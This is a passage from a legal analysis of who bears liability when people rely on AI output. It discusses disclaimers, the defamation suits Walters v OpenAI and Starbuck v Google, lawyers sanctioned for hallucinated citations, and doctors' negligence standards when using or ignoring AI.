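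Lord Griffiths limited his reasoning to modest homes and left open what should happen with industrial property or very expensive houses. In *McCullagh v Lane Fox* (1996), a man paid £875,000 for a house after the seller's agents told him that the plot was nearly an acre, when it was less than half that. The Court of Appeal let the agents rely on their disclaimer. A bank that used a general AI assistant to value a factory could likewise expect a court to let the assistant's provider rely on a disclaimer.

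The Consumer Rights Act 2015 now governs notices to consumers in place of the 1977 test. A notice does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's detriment. Businesses still cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. If Winters, the pastor with blood clots, had a valid negligence claim in England, a disclaimer could not defeat it.

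But neither Act makes a listener's belief reasonable. A developer could concede that its notice does not exclude liability and still argue that anyone who read it would have checked the answer. This argument would have been weak against Mrs Smith, because the red lettering gave her no reason to think the valuation was wrong. It would be much stronger if the notice warned that the assistant did poorly on tenancy law. Such a warning can be hard to tell apart from a refusal of responsibility, since a company can easily write the refusal as helpful advice.

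### The warnings in *Walters v. OpenAI*

American courts have discussed AI warnings mainly in defamation cases, where the claimant is the person an answer describes, not the person who read it. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, was using ChatGPT to research a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) describes the session. Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the complaint, and ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet or read documents. After he tried the same link two more times, it produced a summary that falsely said the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money.

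When Riehl asked for news reports about the case, ChatGPT answered that its knowledge stopped in September 2021, well before the complaint was filed. Users also saw general warnings. OpenAI's brief, available through Law360, describes a warning just below the text box that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". A notice at login stated that the system was "not intended to give advice".

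Walters sued OpenAI in a Georgia state court. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, ending the case without a trial. Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that Georgia law required a statement that readers could reasonably understand as "describing actual facts" about Walters. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the output that way without trying to verify it. She also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, and Walters had admitted suffering no actual damage.

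Riehl, the reader the judge considered, was not an average member of the public. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025), he sat on the foundation's board, knew that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses", and had established within 90 minutes that this one was false. Judge Cason relied on both the general warnings and what ChatGPT had told Riehl about the link and the dates, so we cannot say whether the line below the text box would have been enough by itself. The messages during the session were surely the better evidence, because they gave Riehl the reason this particular summary could not be trusted.

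Goldman, a law professor, thinks the claim was so weak that the ruling settles little. He adds that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, no one will be able to bring such claims any more. Walters had raised the same worry. In Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he compares OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story with "I don't know if this is true or not, but". The comparison is a good one because few people would excuse the gossip.

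AEI, by contrast, welcomes the ruling because it encourages developers both to warn users and to reduce errors. The incentive to reduce errors comes from Cason's finding on carelessness, where OpenAI had unrebutted expert evidence that it had worked on accuracy. Her separate finding on warnings rewards a company for displaying a warning, which takes no effort, and if that warning is enough, the company has less reason to improve accuracy.

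The ruling may also become less convincing over time. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, points out that the more people trust AI, the more likely they are to take its output as fact, regardless of any disclaimer. She expects a similar claim to struggle in England for a different reason, because the claimant must show serious harm to reputation, which is difficult when the only reader did not believe the accusation.

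### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google in Delaware over 22 statements that its AI tools allegedly made between August and October 2025. They included accusations of sexual assault and a criminal record, all of which he says are invented. Google argued that warnings about accuracy meant no reasonable person would rely on such output, and cited *Walters*. Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, on 24 July 2026.

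The judge held that Google had made its argument about warnings too early, without rejecting the argument itself. On a motion to dismiss, a Delaware court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks only whether he could conceivably win. Starbuck's complaint did not mention any warning. Google asked the judge to accept the contents of its notices without formal evidence, and she declined because she could not tell which notice had appeared to which users, or how prominently. *Walters* did not help Google, because the Georgia court had ruled after both sides gathered evidence about what Riehl saw.

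Google also pointed out that Riehl had not believed what he read. Adams replied that Delaware law does not require a reader to believe a defamatory statement, only that a reader would understand it as defamatory. In any case, two people had approached Starbuck about output they had received from Google's AI, and one of them said they believed Starbuck had taken part in the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol.

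Starbuck alleges, among other things, that Google's AI reported giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could hardly claim the AI habitually produces falsehoods and then rely on its report. That is a sensible point about evidence, and a jury may well accept it. Adams held only that the figure was possible and that she could not assume the AI's statements were always false.

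A general warning is also a poor answer to a complaint about a known error. Starbuck alleges that Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. If those letters identified the same falsehoods, Google will have to explain why it kept producing them, and it can't do that by pointing to a notice that AI can make mistakes. The judge observed that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of intentional falsehood.

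Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) says the claims are about Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. But the opinion treats Bard's 2023 output as background to what Google knew, not as part of the defamation Starbuck is suing over.

### What defamation cases leave out

Both courts considered how a reader would understand an answer, which is only the first step in a reliance claim. Riehl could not have brought such a claim, because he neither believed the answer nor acted on it. One of the two people who approached Starbuck may have believed the AI, but nothing suggests that either lost money as a result.

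The standards can also lead to different conclusions about the same answer. A reader might reasonably take a chatbot's answer as a statement of fact and still be careless to risk a house on it. The user's experience matters too. Riehl's long experience of ChatGPT making things up helped OpenAI, and the outcome might be different for a first-time user who saw the same screen, in either kind of case. It also seems harsh that the warnings in Riehl's conversation counted against Walters, who took no part in it and had no chance to act on them. Holding a warning against someone who read it and went ahead is less harsh.

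### Terms of use and advertising

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users agree that they should not rely on an answer as their only source of facts or as a substitute for a professional. They must evaluate every output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. They also must not use output about a person for any purpose that could have a legal or material effect on that person, such as making medical decisions. Read literally, this last rule might stop people from acting on what ChatGPT says about their own symptoms.

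The terms took effect on 1 January 2026. In the same month OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and ask about their test results. OpenAI said the product was not for diagnosis or treatment, which is consistent with its terms. But at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared using the model to talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject, and people generally consult such experts to rely on what they say.

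Microsoft (2025) was blunter, telling consumers that Copilot was "for entertainment purposes only" and warning, "Don't rely on Copilot for important advice." In the same document, Microsoft called Copilot "your personal AI companion" and set rules for shopping through it and letting it carry out tasks, which most people do for practical reasons.

The clause attracted ridicule in April 2026. The Next Web's *Microsoft calls Copilot ‘entertainment only’ while charging $30 a month for it* (2026) contrasts it with Microsoft's promotion of Copilot as an indispensable co-worker. The comparison is a little unfair, because $30 a month was the price of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a business product that the consumer terms did not normally cover. According to Briefly's *Microsoft says Copilot isn't just 'for entertainment purposes'*, Microsoft answered that the phrase dated from Copilot's origins in its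 search engine, was "no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today", and would change with the next update. That statement would help a consumer in court, because it is hard for a company to argue that a careful user should have obeyed a notice it calls out of date.

Anthropic tells users of its AI assistant, Claude, not to rely on any output "without independently confirming" its accuracy. Its terms also contain a more informative warning that output may look accurate because it is detailed or specific and still be materially wrong, but users have to open the terms to find it. Anthropic has also promoted Claude as a way for people to understand their health records, and someone who needs test results explained usually cannot confirm the explanation.

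Smaller companies make bolder promises. In *Through the AI-Looking Glass and What Consumers Find There*, Chase and Harden (2025) cite a web application called AI Lawyer that offers "expert legal help anytime, anywhere". They imagine a woman who wants a divorce agreement and finds a site that advertises "No Attorneys Needed!" A notice telling her to consult an attorney would contradict the reason she chose the site. They write that a company in the United States can put almost any such product online if it adds suitable disclaimers about legal advice, and they want regulation to fill the gap.

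OpenAI's terms also cap the company's total liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, so a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. The terms require private arbitration for most disputes unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account, although small claims courts remain available. Users in Britain and most of Europe have separate terms.

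The cap applies only as far as the law permits. California law governs these terms. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the state's Supreme Court refused to enforce a hospital's release from liability for negligence, partly because patients who need treatment are in no position to bargain. The same court held in 2025 that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. Nobody has tested whether an assistant that answers medical questions is enough like a hospital for *Tunkl* to apply. The cap is probably most enforceable when a careless answer causes an ordinary loss of money.

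### Regulators and the way companies present their systems

A regulator can act on a missing or misleading notice before anyone has lost money. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It suspected that DeepSeek had not warned users clearly and immediately enough that its chatbot could hallucinate. In January 2026 the authority announced that it had closed the case in return for binding commitments to clearer, more visible warnings. It therefore never ruled that the earlier notices were unlawful, but other companies now have a fair idea of what it expects.

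DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission said the company had never tested whether the service's output was as good as a human lawyer's. An order that became final in 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, as Tech Policy Press reported that month in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Florida had sued in June. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and the complaints also allege dangerous medical advice. OpenAI answers that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". The case is only starting, but the allegations concern the overall impression the company gave, and a notice below the text box is only a small part of that impression.

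### Whether people heed general warnings

The legal argument about warnings assumes that reading one makes people more careful. Experiments give this some support. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people questions with answers that were genuine, slightly hallucinated or badly hallucinated. Some participants also saw a warning that the content might be inaccurate. The warning made people better at detecting hallucinations without significantly reducing their trust in the genuine answers.

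That is about the best result a developer could hope for, but the participants were rating answers for accuracy, which encourages suspicion. People who want to know whether they can fly at a discount are thinking about the flight and may be less suspicious of the answer.

In a study closer to real decisions, *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 people either answer logic questions from the American law school admission test or estimate a number from pictures. Participants answered alone, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. One version of the advice carried a fixed disclaimer, another highlighted uncertain passages, and another left the final answer for the participant to work out. These measures reduced overreliance but generally did not make people better at telling when to follow the advice. People who become warier of all advice also reject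 correct advice. In some conditions, participants grew more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

Neither experiment lasted long enough to show what happens when users see the same warning every day for a year, so both probably overstate how well general warnings work. Even so, they weaken the usual defence, because a developer can argue that its notice made users more cautious but will find it harder to argue that the notice helped a particular user recognise a particular false answer.

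Warnings within AI answers have become rare, at least in medicine. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A systematic analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, put 500 medical questions to language models from several years and checked whether the answers said that the system was not a doctor or could not give medical advice. The share of answers that did fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For models that interpret medical images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The study does not cover the models of late 2026, or notices elsewhere on the screen.

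More accurate models tended to include fewer disclaimers, so part of the decline may be defensible because those models have less to warn about. But with fewer disclaimers, the remaining errors are harder to notice. The decline also matters to claims like that of Winters, who alleges that reminders to see a doctor became rarer as his conversations grew longer. A developer that cites its terms of use will have to explain why its model's answers stopped including the same warning.

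### What gives a notice weight

American judges have long given more weight to specific disclaimers than to general ones. In *Danann Realty v. Harris* (1959), a company that had bought a lease alleged that the sellers had lied about the building's expenses and profits. The buyer had agreed in the contract that the sellers had made no representations about expenses, among other listed matters, and that it was not relying on any. New York's highest court dismissed the fraud claim because the buyer had disclaimed reliance on statements about this subject, and said that a general clause would not have been enough. New York courts also make an exception, even to specific disclaimers, for facts that only the speaker can know. On this reasoning, a notice that "answers may contain errors" should do little to make it unreasonable for a customer to rely on what an airline's chatbot says about the airline's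 fares.

The timing of a warning also matters. Riehl received ChatGPT's message about the link in the same session as the false summary, whereas a user probably does not remember a clause in terms they accepted two years ago. The Munich court noted that Google's overview gave no indication that it might be unreliable. A warning also counts for less when the company's advertising contradicts it, because users then have to guess which one the company means, and the advertising is usually what brought them to the product.

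The user must also be able to act on the notice. A user can easily follow "Ring this number before you withdraw anything", but usually can't follow an instruction to confirm every answer independently, because a person who could do that would rarely need the assistant. A court that applied such an instruction literally would be requiring users to do work that the company's product is designed to save them.

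The main objection to demanding more warnings is that people stop noticing them. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling after that. Warnings that changed in appearance held people's attention better. Californians have the same problem with the signs about cancer-causing chemicals that state law has put in car parks, cafés and hotels. If an AI system adds a warning to every answer about a recipe or a film, users will also skip its warning about mixing two drugs.

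This is a strong objection to putting the same warning on every answer, and the Hangzhou court partly meets it by expecting specific warnings where someone's safety or property is at stake. But judges could easily make the problem worse. Companies will display warnings everywhere if judges excuse any company that displayed a general notice, or if they treat the lack of a warning as careless even for trivial questions.

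Specific warnings have a disadvantage for the company too. To write "this assistant often gets the rules for overseas customers wrong", the pension company must already know about the errors. The customer in Spain will then ask why the company did not correct them or stop the chatbot from answering such questions.

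## Judging professionals who use AI output in their work

Most people who use an AI system can't reasonably be expected to check every answer, but solicitors, accountants and doctors have the training to do so. A professional who uses AI output in her advice is both relying on a source and acting as one for her client. The client relies on her because he usually never sees the output and could not test it if he did. If the advice is wrong, a court will ask whether she took reasonable care in giving it, including whether she had good enough grounds for trusting the system.

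Saying that an answer came from a chatbot may protect a friend who forwards it, but it protects a solicitor much less, because her client is paying for her judgment. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that a lawyer who uses AI to assess a claim's chances without telling the client has probably breached her duty. But telling the client would not excuse careless work.

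### Lawyers and invented citations

In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, Sharp (2025) gave the English High Court's judgment on two sets of lawyers who had cited nonexistent cases.

Frederick Ayinde wanted Haringey council to house him while it reviewed its decision on his homelessness. His barrister, Sarah Forey, cited five cases that did not exist in his grounds of claim. The reference number she gave for one of them belongs to a real case about a charity's business rates. When the council's solicitor asked about the cases, Forey drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors", and the law centre that had instructed her sent it. A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

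Forey denied using AI for her research, though she later said she might have read AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. Sharp thought Forey had either knowingly included fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it, either of which would be contempt of court. The court referred her to her regulator but did not bring contempt proceedings, partly because she was extremely junior and there were questions about her supervision. As a result, nobody proved that AI had produced the citations, although this is the best-known English case on AI research.

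In the other case, Hamad Al-Haroun claimed £89.4 million from two companies in a Qatari banking group. He and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, gave the court 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that do not exist. One was to a made-up decision attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. Al-Haroun had done the research himself, partly with public AI tools, and Hussain had relied on it without checking. Sharp called it "extraordinary" that a lawyer depended on his client for legal research. The court referred Hussain to his regulator too, but there was no contempt because he had not known that the cases were fake.

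The judgment requires lawyers who research with AI to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. A lawyer who relies on somebody else's AI research has the same duty, as she would if a trainee had done the work. A tax tribunal had earlier suggested that users could reduce the risk by telling the tool not to answer when it is unsure, but Sharp did not think this would make a material difference.

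Sharp also wrote in June 2025 that freely available chatbots cannot do reliable legal research. Assistants have improved a great deal since then, but the duty to check applies regardless. A 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reported that even specialist legal research tools that retrieve real documents gave hallucinated answers 17% to 33% of the time.

Under Rule 11(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who files a document in an American federal court certifies that, to the best of their belief "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments have a proper basis. Holmes (2026) applied the idea in the US Tax Court in *Clinco v. Commissioner*. The Internal Revenue Service said that the late Peter Clinco's restaurant had underreported its receipts by about $2.2 million. His lawyer, Abraham Wagner, argued that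 the official notice was invalid because nobody had signed it in ink, and cited four cases, three of which appear to have been invented by AI. After the government pointed this out, Wagner listed one of the three again in his reply.

Holmes called citing fictitious cases "a recipe for sanctions" and a clear violation of Rule 11(b). The Tax Court has no full equivalent of that rule, but lawyers who practice there must follow professional conduct rules that forbid knowingly false statements of law and require them to correct false statements they have made. Holmes was not certain that Wagner had used AI, and left him with only "a bit of embarrassment". He thinks people without lawyers need different treatment because they are not bound by professional ethics. They bring more than three-quarters of the Tax Court's cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Court Navigates AI Misuse Rules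 for Self-Represented Filers* (2026).

Judges impose these penalties to protect the court, and a client who wants compensation has to sue the lawyer and prove a loss. Proving a loss would have been difficult in both *Ayinde* and *Clinco*. Haringey had housed Ayinde before the costs hearing, and American courts had rejected Clinco's argument about signatures since the 1930s, so genuine research would not have saved the argument. The defendant in *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC* is in a stronger position. Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions* reports that in February 2026 a federal court in New York entered a default judgment against the defendant because its lawyer kept filing false citations. To recover from the lawyer, the defendant would still have to show that it would have done better with a careful lawyer.

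A lawyer's conduct after the mistake comes to light matters a great deal. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, classify an unnoticed fake citation as a failure of competence and diligence. It becomes a breach of the duty of candour if the lawyer still relies on the case after learning, or having strong notice, that it is false. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, the lawyers kept vouching for invented decisions after the judge had questioned whether they existed. In *United States v. Cohen*, by contrast, the court imposed no sanction because it did not find bad faith.

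*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) gives the most recent count of such decisions, over 2,293. The figure is from a public database kept by the lawyer Damien Charlotin, which listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill AI. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* explains that the database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Some of those parties had no lawyer. The count shows that the problem is common, but not how often lawyers who use AI get a citation wrong, because nobody counts the correct filings or the fakes that no one noticed.

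### When checking takes as long as the work

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if earlier testing has given her a reasonable basis for relying on the tool's results. New York's courts adopted a policy in 2026 with a model rule that individual judges can apply. Under that rule, anyone who uses AI for a filing must "carefully review" the filing and make sure it contains no fictitious cases.

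Whether the tool still saves time depends on the kind of error the lawyer is looking for. Suppose a research memo would take her five hours by hand. An AI assistant drafts it in a few minutes, with 20 citations, and she needs six minutes to look up and read the relevant part of each case. The check takes two hours, so she has saved nearly three. But the draft may have missed a case that decides the question. Williams points out that a reader can't tell from a document what is missing from it, so the lawyer can find the omission only by doing the research again. If that takes another three hours, the tool has saved her no time, although two searches may well produce a better memo than one.

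Checking only a sample of the citations would be quicker but risky. Restrepo and colleagues use a very simplified mathematical model of a language model to show how a long run of correct text can end in a fabrication. We shouldn't infer much about real systems from their model, but the case against sampling doesn't depend on it. A lawyer who finds the first six citations correct will probably read the seventh less carefully, and one invented case is enough to embarrass her client.

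A private user can weigh the effort of checking an AI system's output against the money at stake and decide to take the risk. A lawyer has less freedom to do this, because the client bears most of the loss. If proper checking would take more time than the tool saves, she should do that task without the tool and use it only for work she can check quickly, such as finding a clause in a long contract.

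Williams mainly objects that these rules require lawyers to understand each tool's limitations, which hardly anyone has measured. Studies of legal AI report how often particular tools fail, but not how serious the errors are or how likely a reviewer is to catch them. This is a fair criticism of requiring a legal aid clinic to judge a tool's general reliability, but it does not excuse anyone from looking up a case, which is free on the National Archives' website.

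### Doctors between the software and the patient

Under the learned intermediary rule in American law, a drug company generally meets its duty to warn about a medicine's risks by warning the prescribing doctor. The doctor, who knows the patient, must then tell the patient about the risks that matter. The rule protects the company from claims that it failed to warn the patient. If the doctor didn't pass on those risks, the patient can sue the doctor for malpractice.

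In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, Etkin and Joralemon (2026) argue that how the rule works depends on who receives the AI's advice. If hospital software flags a possible drug interaction and a doctor decides what to do about it, the rule may protect the developer. If a chatbot advises the patient directly, there is no doctor in between, so the reason for the protection disappears. The developer would then owe the patient a duty, though courts have not settled whether it would be a duty of reasonable care or a stricter form of product liability. Winters, the pastor who followed ChatGPT's recovery plan, alleges this kind of direct advice.

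The rule may not suit generative AI even when a doctor is involved, because it assumes that the doctor can judge the product's risks. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on misdiagnosis, argues that a doctor is less able than the developer to notice when a language model's evidence is made up. This is more convincing when the doctor cannot easily check the output. She can look up a drug interaction in a minute, but she usually cannot work out why a model labelled a scan abnormal.

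Etkin and Joralemon's most original claim is that doctors may have to ask patients what a chatbot has told them. They cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults, in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information and nearly a third of those users had changed their medication because of it. American hospitals' safety standards already require staff to ask which medicines and supplements a patient takes. Staff who ask only that would not learn about a drug the patient has stopped taking, or is thinking of starting, on a chatbot's advice. Asking what a chatbot has said takes a few seconds. No court is known to have held a doctor negligent for not asking, and a claimant would have trouble proving negligence while few other doctors ask.

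American device law also depends on what the doctor can check. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, but a statute exempts some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. To qualify, the software must work with medical information, such as patient records or guidelines, support a professional's decisions, and not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it to diagnose or treat a patient (statutory wording reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance*, 2026).

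The FDA's latest guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is dated 29 January and replaced a version issued 23 days earlier. The consultancy Hardian Health writes in *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* that the FDA now allows more explicitly for software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list of options. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA also suggests that developers disclose the software's intended use, the patients it is for, the information it needs, and a plain account of how they built and tested it.

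A conventional drug-interaction checker can meet the independent-review requirement by showing the study behind its warning. A language model has more difficulty because its explanation is also generated text and may not describe how it reached the answer. Even a real citation helps only if the doctor has time to read the source. The exemption also does not decide malpractice claims, since a doctor may be careless in following exempt software or careful in relying on a regulated device that has passed good trials.

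### Negligence by not using AI

A professional can also harm a client by refusing a good tool. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* sets out three of the UK Taskforce's examples of professionals it thinks could be negligent: a radiologist who does without an affordable system that is extremely effective at finding tumours, an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could ever review, and a solicitor who does not tell a client that an AI tool might help with a huge number of documents. The Taskforce also thinks the standard will change as the tools do.

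*The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American case, is the classic authority for this idea. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast. Other tugs heard a gale forecast on the radio and took shelter. These two had no working radio, so they carried on and lost two barges off New Jersey. Most tug companies did not supply radios at the time, but the court still held the tugs' owner liable because a reliable set was cheap.

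American courts have applied this reasoning less readily to doctors, whom they have traditionally judged by the customs of their own profession. The best-known exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Eye specialists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because the disease is rare at that age. A 32-year-old woman lost much of her sight to it, and Washington's Supreme Court held her doctors liable because the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

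English law is also fairly protective of doctors. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) expects the *Bolam* test to remain central. Under that test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did, as long as that opinion withstands logical analysis. A radiologist can therefore decline to use AI if other responsible radiologists do the same for good reasons, for example because nobody has tested the system on patients like hers. These reasons will be harder to find as researchers complete more trials.

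Some of the best evidence comes from breast screening. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* on a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. In one group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, software scored the scans for risk and marked suspicious areas, and usually only the high-risk scans went to two radiologists. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms.

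Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the additional cancers found with AI might never have harmed anyone. The trial is good evidence that a screening programme could be failing some patients by rejecting such a system. It is weaker evidence against a radiologist who overrules the software on one scan, because radiologists made the final decisions in both groups.

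In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) objects to basing liability on a system's average accuracy, because a system can outperform doctors overall and still do worse for a minority group. She would base it instead on whether the hospital has validated the system and whether a doctor can understand its advice. Validation seems the better requirement. Doctors prescribe many drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

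A patient who sues over a failure to use AI must also prove that it would have helped. This may be fairly easy if the hospital kept the scan, because an expert can run it through the software. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes that the Taskforce expects such experiments. But the developer may have replaced the version that was available at the time, and a better result from a newer version would be weak evidence that the old one would have helped.

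### How mock jurors treat doctors who overrule AI

A doctor who disagrees with an AI system may have to explain why to a jury. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a story about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, 50.0% held the radiologist liable when AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% did when AI had flagged it. For the cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%.

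When the researchers told participants that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who blamed the radiologist for overruling it on the bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, about the same as when the AI had also missed the bleed. This reaction is sensible, because a radiologist who accepted every alarm from such a system would be wrong on half of them.

The order in which a radiologist reads a scan and sees the AI result also affects how people judge the radiologist. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* (*Nature Health*, March 2026) reports how 282 people judged a story in which AI had correctly flagged a bleed and the radiologist had dismissed it. The patient suffered the same injury in both versions of the story. Of those told that the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI result already visible, 74.7% sided with the patient,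 compared with 52.9% of those told that the radiologist had read it alone first and then again with the AI result.

The radiologists in these stories had missed something that was really there. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, also tested unusual advice. They asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors to read about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

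When AI recommended the standard dose, the Americans gave an average of 5.45 to the doctor who accepted it and 4.74 to the one who rejected it. When it recommended the non-standard dose, the averages were 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting, which the researchers treated as equivalent. Both German groups showed a similar pattern. Participants therefore did not judge the doctor more harshly for following AI away from standard care than for ignoring it, contrary to what some legal scholars had feared. However, the researchers had set a wide margin for equivalence, so there could still be a modest difference. Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants were on balance willing to excuse the doctor in every scenario.

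Unlike real jurors, these participants did not hear expert witnesses or argue with one another. The experiments also do not cover cases in which a doctor accepts a false alarm and the patient has an unnecessary operation. If doctors conclude from the radiology results that they should never disagree with AI, some patients will have treatment they do not need.

### Choosing, checking and recording

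A professional's care starts before she asks the system anything. The UK Taskforce says she may be negligent if she fails to investigate a tool, understand its limits or test it for the task. An insecure system is the wrong place for a confidential client letter, and a general chatbot is a poor choice for reading scans when a tested device is available. According to the Journal of Accountancy, American accountants have similar written standards, which allow them to rely reasonably on tools but leave them responsible for the work.

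A professional should check AI output more carefully when a mistake could do more harm to her client or patient. A doctor who uses an AI assistant to simplify a leaflet about sprained ankles can read the result through once. If she asks it about the dose of a blood thinner for a patient with kidney disease, she should look the dose up in a recognised reference work, even if the assistant has always been right before. Similarly, a lawyer can skim an AI summary of her own meeting notes but must read every case she cites to a court.

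She also needs a record of how she used the output. Clyde & Co advise doctors to write down why they used a chatbot, what they asked, why they agreed with the answer and how they applied it to the patient. A useful note can be as short as "Assistant found no interaction between these two drugs; the formulary lists one; not prescribed." In England, a missing record can count against the professional. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), the Court of Appeal held that judges should view a claimant's evidence generously if the defendant's breach of duty has made the facts hard to prove. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce would extend this to a professional who should have recorded a decision about whether an output was reliable but did not.

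Such a record can also hurt her. A log showing that she dismissed an alarm after two seconds would be strong evidence for the patient. But if she recorded that she had read the scan herself first, and why she disagreed with the software, a jury could weigh that as well as the fact that the software was right.

Even careful doctors will sometimes act on AI output that is wrong. Clyde & Co point out that if the doctor reasonably relied on the tool, the claim against her fails, and the injured patient may have to seek compensation from the companies that developed or supplied it.

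## Deciding who bears the loss

If the companies behind the tool were careful too, the patient may recover nothing. By default, English law leaves a loss that nobody caused by fault with whoever suffered it, unless a contract shifts it, as Slaughter and May explain in their summary of the Taskforce's statement. American law has much the same default. A listener who wants someone else to pay has to show that a rule shifts the loss to them.

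One such rule is the "non-delegable" duty that English hospitals owe their patients, which keeps a hospital responsible for treatment even when it gives part of the work to somebody else. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes the Taskforce's example of an NHS trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even if it took every reasonable step, and would have to claim money back from the developer. But Shoosmiths note that such duties are rare and arise in places such as prisons, care homes and schools. An airline owes its passengers no such duty for its chatbot's answers.

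### What the listener lost by relying

Damages usually put the listener where they would have been without the false statement, which is the measure Rivers described in *Moffatt*. Suppose an auction house's chatbot tells a collector that a print is signed, and she pays £5,000 for it. The print is unsigned and worth £3,000, while a signed copy would be worth £9,000. She can claim the £2,000 she lost by relying on the chatbot, but not the £6,000 difference in value between a signed and an unsigned print. The American Restatement uses the same measure and adds other losses that follow from the reliance, such as the cost of insuring the print at the wrong value.

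If the auction house had promised in the contract of sale that the print was signed, she could claim £6,000, the difference in value between a signed print and the one she received. A claimant's lawyer will therefore look for a promise in the chatbot's answer before falling back on a claim of carelessness.

The listener also has to prove what would have happened otherwise. The London tenant who stopped paying rent on an assistant's advice must show that she would have kept paying without it. If she had already lost her job, the landlord might have evicted her anyway.

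### Losses outside the purpose of the answer

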